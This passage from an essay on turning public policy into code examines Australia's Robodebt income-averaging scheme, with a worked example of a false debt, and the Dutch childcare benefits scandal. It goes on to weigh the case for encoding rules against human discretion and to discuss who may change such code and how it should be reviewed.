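Suchman is right about everyday conversation at the agency, but the other argument applies to an instruction to start a recovery. Clause 6 requires officers to report unlawful orders, and a team leader who wants an early start would benefit from being vague. The agency could therefore require a label only for messages that start, stop or change a recovery. Even then, it should check how officers use the labels. Christine Bullen and John Bennett, who studied office software in use around 1990, found that many people ignored The Coordinator's categories and used it as ordinary email.

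### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that the street-level officials Lipsky described had vanished from some large agencies, and that system analysts and software designers had become the key people. A designer who chooses an income limit affects every family in the system, usually without meeting any of them, while an officer judging a hardship case affects only one family.

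Designers in this sense need not be programmers. Nouws (2026) argues in *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a dissertation on public algorithms, that public servants underestimate their influence on such systems as long as they do not see themselves as designers. Robodebt fits this description well, because senior officials and ministers made the decisive choices.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Social Security Act based benefits on each fortnight's actual income so that people had support when they earned little or nothing.

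Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints Commissioner Catherine Holmes's overview of what went wrong. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared tax records with benefit records and treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Each year its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

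Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and initially covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It replaced most of the officers' work with this procedure:

1. The system compared the income that an employer had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared.
2. If the figures differed, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person didn't reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, which was often the whole year.
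4. If the average was above the amount that a person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.
5. The department demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty.

Step 3 moved the burden of proof onto the person. People had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. To force people online, officials left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the pilots, so the full scheme's planners could expect averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The department was by then sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year.

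The Robodebt system could not depart from its rules when a case looked odd. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission as calling the system "extremely rigid".

### A false debt from correct arithmetic

An invented case, separate from the six-clause policy, shows how averaging creates a debt. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit, earning nothing. The benefit rules let her earn $150 a fortnight (the free area), and each dollar above that reduces her benefit by 50 cents (the taper):

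```
reduction for a fortnight = 50% × (income in that fortnight − $150)
                            or $0 if the income is $150 or less
```

| | With her actual income | With her averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 |
| Reduction for each fortnight | $0 | 50% × ($500 − $150) = $175 |
| Reduction over 13 fortnights | $0 | 13 × $175 = $2,275 |

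The agency correctly paid her the full benefit, but after averaging she appears to owe $2,275. With a 10% penalty, the demand would be for $2,502.50.

The arithmetic is correct, and the code would pass every test based on an instruction to spread annual income over 26 fortnights. The fault is that the code expresses a different norm from the one in the Act. Averaging can also be more lenient than the legal rule. If she had been on benefit all year, and her benefit had been large enough to absorb the reductions, averaging would have reduced it by $4,550 instead of the correct $5,525. A tolerance for small discrepancies would therefore not fix the problem.

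Many people have incomes like hers. Austaxpolicy, an Australian policy blog, mentions students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The real system also had faults in its code. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and when it failed to match an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice. If it double-counted the earnings of the woman in the example, her average would rise to $1,000 and her false debt would more than double. Fixing this fault would still leave her with a false debt of $2,275.

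The government's response in 2017 followed this pattern. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts that the department paused the online system in January to improve it. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, described many technical problems but concluded that the underlying rules accurately reflected the law. The scheme then resumed with averaging still in place.

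Both kinds of fault seem to have occurred in another Australian scheme. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some severe automated welfare penalties were due to resume in late October 2026. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to implement social security policy. The department promised to change the IT system and improve guidance and training, but advocates doubted that it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

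### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Robodebt's central flaw was known before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that income averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

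Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals later cancelled some debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept using the method for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, finally rejected the use of averages as the only evidence. In November, the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

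*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. From 2020 the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 of them and cancelled the unpaid debts of others. Carney puts the total of refunds and cancelled debts at $1.751 billion.

That did not compensate people for the harm. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) describes how some went without food or fell deeply into debt, and some died by suicide. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of about $3,800 each. The scheme's total cost to the government now exceeds $2.4 billion. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) shows that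 parliament had passed a bill on these payments by 18 September 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* explains that the payments will be exempt from tax and from benefit income tests, so nobody should lose benefits by accepting them.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial.

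These findings suggest that better encoding alone would not have been enough. Comparing the code with the Act would have revealed the fault, but government lawyers had already identified it without seeing any code. The department needed people who would act on the warning, or outsiders who could see the rules.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Strict rules and the officials who applied them caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which people often cite as a case of a harmful algorithm. Parents received an allowance towards the cost of childcare and had to pay the rest themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance for the year.

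Suppose childcare cost €10,000 and the allowance covered 90% of it. A mother received €9,000 and had to pay the remaining €1,000, but could prove only €900 of that payment. Under a proportionate rule, her accepted costs would be €9,900 and her allowance €8,910, so she would repay €90. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €9,000.

The legislation did not clearly require this, but the tax authority interpreted it that way, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the interpretation until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. They refused normal instalment plans to parents they labelled grossly negligent, often on weak grounds. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020,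 and the government resigned the following month.

Software also contributed, through a risk model that selected applications for officials to check. One of its factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which made the selection discriminatory. But the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even if the authority had selected them at random.

A human judgement point would have done little for these parents, because officials and judges believed that the law left them nothing to decide. Testing the code against the official interpretation would not have helped either. An encoder could still have drawn attention to the rule by calculating what happens when a parent is €100 short and showing the result to a minister, though the minister might not have acted. Carney cites research by Maarten Bouwmeester that lists political pressure for strict conditions, complicated rules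 and a lack of legal aid among the reasons checks on automated welfare fail.

### The case for encoding

People who favour encoding can fairly reply that human discretion has a poor record too. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka tries to show bureaucracy from the officials' side but accepts that the public often experiences it as demeaning and arbitrary.

Studies show that the same formal rules can produce different outcomes depending on who applies them and to whom. "Refugee Roulette" (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared US immigration judges and found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same court. Differences between individual cases are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Sanford Schram and colleagues (2009) gave welfare case managers in Florida descriptions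 of invented clients who had broken a rule. If the description mentioned an earlier sanction, the managers were more likely to sanction a client with a typically Black name than one with a typically white name.

A program that never receives a name can't react to it, although it may still discriminate through other data, such as an address. It also treats identical inputs identically, which makes mistakes easier to trace. The Australian government could identify the people who were owed Robodebt refunds because the same method, income averaging, had produced their debts. If hundreds of officers had each been unfair in their own way, nobody could have identified everyone who was owed a refund. But a faulty program can harm far more people than an unfair officer, who affects only the people whose files she handles. Income averaging harmed hundreds of thousands before the government abandoned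 it.

Encoding can also make rules visible if governments publish the code, which is an aim of Rules as Code. The blog post *Computing can help fix red tape—but it shouldn’t write the rules* argues that this would also help people and software interpret rules more consistently and notice conflicts. Publication might have made a difference in Robodebt, where debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount, and even Cabinet did not learn about averaging from the proposal. If the department had had to publish its rules in 2015, any welfare lawyer could have compared step 3 with the Act.

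The argument is strongest for rules that are already definite, such as the taper in the example. It is weaker where officers use discretion to prevent a rule from doing harm, because taking discretion away from biased officers also takes it away from sensible ones. An agency can get some of the benefit without automating the decision, for instance by using software to flag similar files that two officers treated differently.

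### Whether code or text prevails

If the code and the text of a public norm disagree, the text should normally prevail, because the legislature or the agency's governing body adopted the text. The post on red tape also rejects the idea that computation could give rules their legitimacy or meaning.

A policy's text and the program that encodes it could both be made official, as Canada does with the English and French texts of its federal statutes. Canadian courts look for a meaning that both texts share, and if one text is vague and the other precise, that is usually the precise one. If the policy said "serious hardship" and the program said "income below $600 a week", the program's figure would tend to prevail, and the phrase would lose its open texture without anyone having decided to remove it.

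Because the text takes priority, a debtor in the illustration must be able to argue from it, and an officer of the agency can't answer that the computer has already applied it. If a tribunal overturns a decision, the agency has to check whether the fault lies in the facts of that case or in the rule. If the rule is at fault, the agency must correct the code and review the other cases decided under it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for bringing tribunal decisions with wider legal significance to the attention of senior officials, and wanted important first-instance decisions published.

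### Who may change the code

The right to edit a file should not include the right to change the norm. If a programmer typed "and" where the agency had agreed on "or", she can correct it once a colleague has checked the change. Anyone who wants to reinterpret "until 28 days after written notice" needs the policy lawyer's approval. Only someone with the power to amend the policy can raise the $200 threshold, even though that changes just one number. Amendments need dates, so that old cases keep the rules that applied to them. In an emergency any officer should be able to stop the program, but restarting it with different rules should need the usual approval.

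Guitton and colleagues recommend reviewing such projects regularly after launch, because court decisions and social norms change even when the statute does not. They also want project teams to publish what they foresaw and what they missed. A review by the same team may repeat its original mistake, so the Royal Commission proposed that a separate body monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine.

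The Australian Government accepted the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. But Carney concludes that, as the reforms stand, the workings of a new scheme like Robodebt would remain secret, and the rules proposed in 2026 are unfinished. An agency that wants outsiders to find its mistakes can publish its code and its record of interpretations without waiting for a law.
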